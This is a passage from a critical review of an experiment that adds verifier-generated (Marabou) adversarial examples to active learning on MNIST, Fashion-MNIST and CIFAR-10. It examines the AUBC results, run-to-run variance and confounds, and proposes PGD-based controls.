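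Requiring some pixel to differ by a larger amount would prevent near-duplicates, but with 784 pixels and two directions each, it gives the solver 1,568 alternatives for every earlier answer. Excluding the whole linear region around an answer takes less computation. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes how to enumerate counterexamples region by region. For a network with 32 hidden neurons, the next answer must put at least one of the 32 ReLUs in a different state, which a MILP can express as a single linear constraint of the same form as $h(j,b) \ge 1$ in VENUS.

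Another remedy comes from the verification of ordinary programs. The verifier in *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants* (2022) looks for a counterexample that is preferably at least a distance $m$ from the last one. The method raises $m$ after a success and lowers it after a failure, so nobody has to guess the right distance in advance.

Like the linear program of Bastani and colleagues, the implementation tries only the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score at $x$, as the target class. A failed query therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust at that distance.

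Second, the query starts from the network's own label, which may be wrong. The networks in this experiment averaged less than 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they mislabelled most randomly selected images. If a network labels a cat as a dog and "cat" is the runner-up, Marabou returns a nearby image that the network correctly labels as a cat. That image lies close to a decision boundary and may still be useful for training.

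### Twenty rounds on three data sets

Spiegelman and colleagues ran each experiment five times, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each network had one hidden layer, with 32 neurons for the two greyscale sets and 128 for CIFAR-10. A run lasted 20 rounds, and each round added 50 labelled images on the greyscale sets or 1,000 on CIFAR-10, followed by ten passes over the training data. The initial labelled set was the same size as one batch, so a run ended with 1,050 labels on the greyscale sets or 21,000 on CIFAR-10.

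They combined the added examples with three ways of selecting images: DFAL, random selection and BADGE. BADGE estimates how strongly each image would change the output layer's weights, and picks a batch with large and varied effects.

The main measure is the area under the accuracy-budget curve (AUBC). The curve plots test accuracy against the number of labels, so the area rewards a method for becoming accurate early. *Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) calculates the area by adding up trapezoids. If $b_i$ is the number of labels after round $i$ and $a_i$ the accuracy, dividing by the total width gives a value between 0 and 1:

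$$\text{AUBC} = \frac{1}{b_N - b_0} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} (b_{i+1} - b_i)\,\frac{a_i + a_{i+1}}{2} .$$

A network with accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% at 50, 100 and 150 labels scores 0.775. A difference of 0.01 between two methods is an average difference of one percentage point in accuracy over the whole process.

The table shows the scores without added examples and with up to ten per labelled image. For DFAL, one of the ten always comes from DeepFool, and the other nine come from FGSM or Marabou.

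| Selection | Data set | None added | FGSM | Verifier | Verifier minus FGSM, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE | MNIST | 0.8250 | 0.8708 | 0.8738 | +0.30 |
| BADGE | Fashion-MNIST | 0.7294 | 0.7729 | 0.7812 | +0.83 |
| BADGE | CIFAR-10 | 0.3723 | 0.3637 | 0.3820 | +1.83 |
| BADGE | Average | 0.6423 | 0.6691 | 0.6790 | +0.99 |
| DFAL | MNIST | 0.8356 | 0.8720 | 0.8680 | −0.40 |
| DFAL | Fashion-MNIST | 0.7163 | 0.7681 | 0.7626 | −0.55 |
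| DFAL | CIFAR-10 | 0.3664 | 0.3664 | 0.3768 | +1.04 |
| DFAL | Average | 0.6394 | 0.6688 | 0.6691 | +0.03 |
| Random | MNIST | 0.8079 | 0.8522 | 0.8408 | −1.14 |
| Random | Fashion-MNIST | 0.7203 | 0.7575 | 0.7640 | +0.65 |
| Random | CIFAR-10 | 0.3706 | 0.3697 | 0.3878 | +1.81 |
| Random | Average | 0.6329 | 0.6598 | 0.6642 | +0.44 |

Verifier examples gave higher scores than FGSM examples in six of the nine pairings. On the two greyscale sets, each type raised the score by about 4.3 points on average. The overall advantage of verifier examples comes from CIFAR-10, where they raised the score by 1.0 points with BADGE and 1.7 with random selection, while FGSM examples lowered it by 0.9 and a negligible 0.1.

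The gain of 4.3 points over no added examples is large for this field. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning*, found that methods which select uncertain images generally beat random selection by only 1 to 3 points on standard image sets. But much of the gain may come from longer training. The added examples make the training set up to 11 times larger, so ten passes over it involve about ten times as many weight updates. On MNIST, the last round has roughly 330 updates without added examples and up to 3,460 with them. Training a network on ten plain or randomly noised copies of each image would have shown how much the adversarial changes contribute.

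Spiegelman and colleagues also propose a selection method, FVAAL, which estimates each image's distance to the decision boundary by searching for the smallest FGSM step that changes the label. It then adds examples from Marabou to the selected images. The method uses a binary search, which can miss the smallest successful step because FGSM doesn't guarantee that all larger steps also succeed. FVAAL's average score of 0.6736 is second only to BADGE with verifier examples. Without added examples it scores 0.6398, about the same as DFAL, so nearly all of its advantage over DFAL comes from the extra images. No version of FVAAL replaces Marabou's examples with more FGSM examples, so its result doesn't show which source is better.

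### Five runs and small differences

If the two sources were equally good and the nine pairings independent, one or the other would win at least six pairings by chance in about half of all experiments, and the verifier would do so in about a quarter. The size of the differences is therefore more informative than the number of wins, but the published scores don't include a measure of how much the five runs varied.

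Active learning results can vary widely between runs. Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, ran one well-performing selection method 100 times on the same data set, then drew groups of those runs and treated each group as a published experiment. In some groups of five, the method looked worse than random selection, although it was better on average over all 100 runs. Results from groups of 50 were close to that average.

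In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023), the standard deviation of AUBC between runs on a collection of skin-lesion photographs ranged from 0.002 to 0.034, with a median of about 0.01. If the standard deviation in Marabou's experiment were also 0.01, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Only the CIFAR-10 results for BADGE and random selection would then be more than two standard errors from zero. This is a rough guide because the data and networks are different, but it suggests that the small differences on the greyscale sets may be noise.

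### Are the verifier's examples more varied?

Spiegelman and colleagues suspect that Marabou's examples work better because they are more varied. FGSM moves an image along one fixed direction, so its ten examples differ only in their distance from the original image, while Marabou can search the whole box around it.

To measure variety, they took 50 images selected in the last round, collected all their adversarial examples and recorded the hidden layer's outputs for each example. They then computed the distance between every pair of examples. The table shows the average distances.

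| Selection | MNIST, FGSM / verifier | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM / verifier | CIFAR-10, FGSM / verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE | 26.2 / 33.6 | 28.6 / 35.0 | 6.9 / 10.2 |
| DFAL | 24.5 / 31.4 | 27.8 / 32.6 | 6.7 / 8.7 |
| Random | 26.5 / 36.6 | 28.7 / 36.5 | 7.7 / 9.9 |

The verifier's average is between 17% and 48% larger in all nine pairings. But with ten examples for each of 50 images, only 2,250 of the 124,750 pairs in the average (1.8%) share an original image. Marabou could return ten near-identical examples for every image and the average would hardly change. Averaging only over pairs that share an original would test the explanation directly.

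The scale of the distances is also uncertain, because each variant's examples were run through the network trained by that variant. Doubling the hidden layer's weights and biases and halving the output weights would double every distance in the table but leave every score unchanged, since doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. Some of the difference could therefore come from the networks rather than the examples. Running both sets of examples through one network would remove this problem.

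Even if the measurements are right, they don't match the accuracy results well. With random selection on MNIST, the verifier's examples had the largest average distance in the table, 38% above FGSM's, but FGSM's accuracy was 1.1 points higher. DFAL shows the same mismatch on both greyscale sets. More variety may still help, but these measurements are weak evidence that it does.

### "Substantially more" than gradient attacks

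Spiegelman and colleagues claim in their abstract that verifier examples "contribute substantially more" than those from standard gradient-based attacks. Averaged over the nine pairings, the advantage is half a percentage point. On MNIST, FGSM is ahead by 0.4 points, and they describe the results on the two greyscale datasets as similar. Only the CIFAR-10 results, where the average advantage is 1.6 points, could support the claim.

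They also compare Marabou directly with only one attack, FGSM, and beating FGSM doesn't show an advantage over a stronger attack such as PGD.

The two arms used changes of different sizes as well. FGSM changed pixels by 0.05 to 0.1, or about 13 to 26 brightness levels. For BADGE and random selection, Marabou started with a limit of 0.01, less than three levels, and went further only when it found nothing. For DFAL, it started with DFAL's own distance plus 0.05. (DFAL as first published measures that distance in $L_2$, which is never smaller than the largest change to any one pixel. If the experiments kept that measure, the box was wider than the name $\varepsilon$ suggests.)

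This difference in size could explain the pattern in the results. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so they remain easy to recognise after a change of 0.1, and even this tiny network can learn from the altered versions. Colour photographs depend on finer differences in brightness, and the CIFAR-10 networks were already performing poorly. Strongly altered photographs may have used up capacity that the networks needed for clean ones. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues also lost accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

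The original version of DFAL supports this explanation. It adds one example per image, generated by DeepFool, a gradient attack designed to find the smallest change that makes the classifier err. This version scored 0.3767 on CIFAR-10, the one data set where the verifier consistently beat FGSM. Adding nine verifier examples per image left the score almost unchanged at 0.3768, and adding nine FGSM examples lowered it to 0.3664.

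More examples did help DFAL on the greyscale datasets. The nine Marabou examples raised its score by 1.3 points on MNIST and 0.9 on Fashion-MNIST, and the nine FGSM examples raised it by 1.7 and 1.5 points respectively.

The comparison is also unequal in computing time. FGSM needs one gradient per image and almost no computation for each further example, while each Marabou query may take up to 30 minutes. On CIFAR-10, a full set of ten examples for 1,000 images in each of 20 rounds requires 200,000 successful queries per run. If one query in a hundred reached the limit, those queries alone would take 1,000 hours. Spiegelman and colleagues report neither the total time nor how many examples Marabou returned, so the verifier arm may also have trained on fewer images.

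A long search can still be worthwhile if each label requires a specialist's time, as active learning assumes. But other ways of finding many failures may use that time better. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) argues that restarting a verifier or an attack for every new counterexample takes a lot of computation. Its method instead builds an explanation of one violation and uses it to find more. On a simulated F16 aircraft, the method took 513 seconds to find one counterexample and 650 seconds to find 50.

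### A control that could settle the question

PGD with random restarts would be a fairer baseline than FGSM. For each image, it should search the same box as Marabou, target the same runner-up class and supply the same number of examples. Examples that are nearly identical after rounding to 8-bit pixels should count once in both arms. If PGD then matched the verifier, the CIFAR-10 advantage would have come from the size of the changes or from FGSM's use of a single direction, and a developer could do without the verifier.

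A second PGD arm should get as much computing time as Marabou. It could run thousands of restarts and keep the ten examples farthest apart, which would test the variety explanation more directly than the distances above. Random selection is best for the first comparison, because all arms can then train on the same labelled images. With BADGE or DFAL, the networks select different images as soon as their weights differ, so any difference in accuracy combines the effects of selection and added examples.

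If the verifier arm still outperformed both PGD arms, the verifier would probably be finding useful failures that PGD misses. Zhou and colleagues had to train their networks specially to hide such failures from PGD. In small, ordinarily trained networks with a decision boundary close to most images, PGD would probably find many adversarial examples.

The number of runs matters as much as the choice of attack. Werner and colleagues use 50 runs per experiment. That many would take little compute for the gradient arms and would be feasible for Marabou at least on the greyscale sets, where a run needs up to 10,000 successful queries on a network with 32 hidden neurons.

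No replication of the experiment or reply to it seems to have appeared by October 2026. The nearest later work is *ActiveAugment* (2026), which uses measures from active learning to choose, during training, the image transformations to which the network is most sensitive. It also aims to make extra images where the network is weak, but it doesn't use a verifier, so it can't show how verifier examples compare with those from gradient attacks. The tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, July 2026) shows how to install Marabou, the tool needed to repeat the experiment, with a single command.
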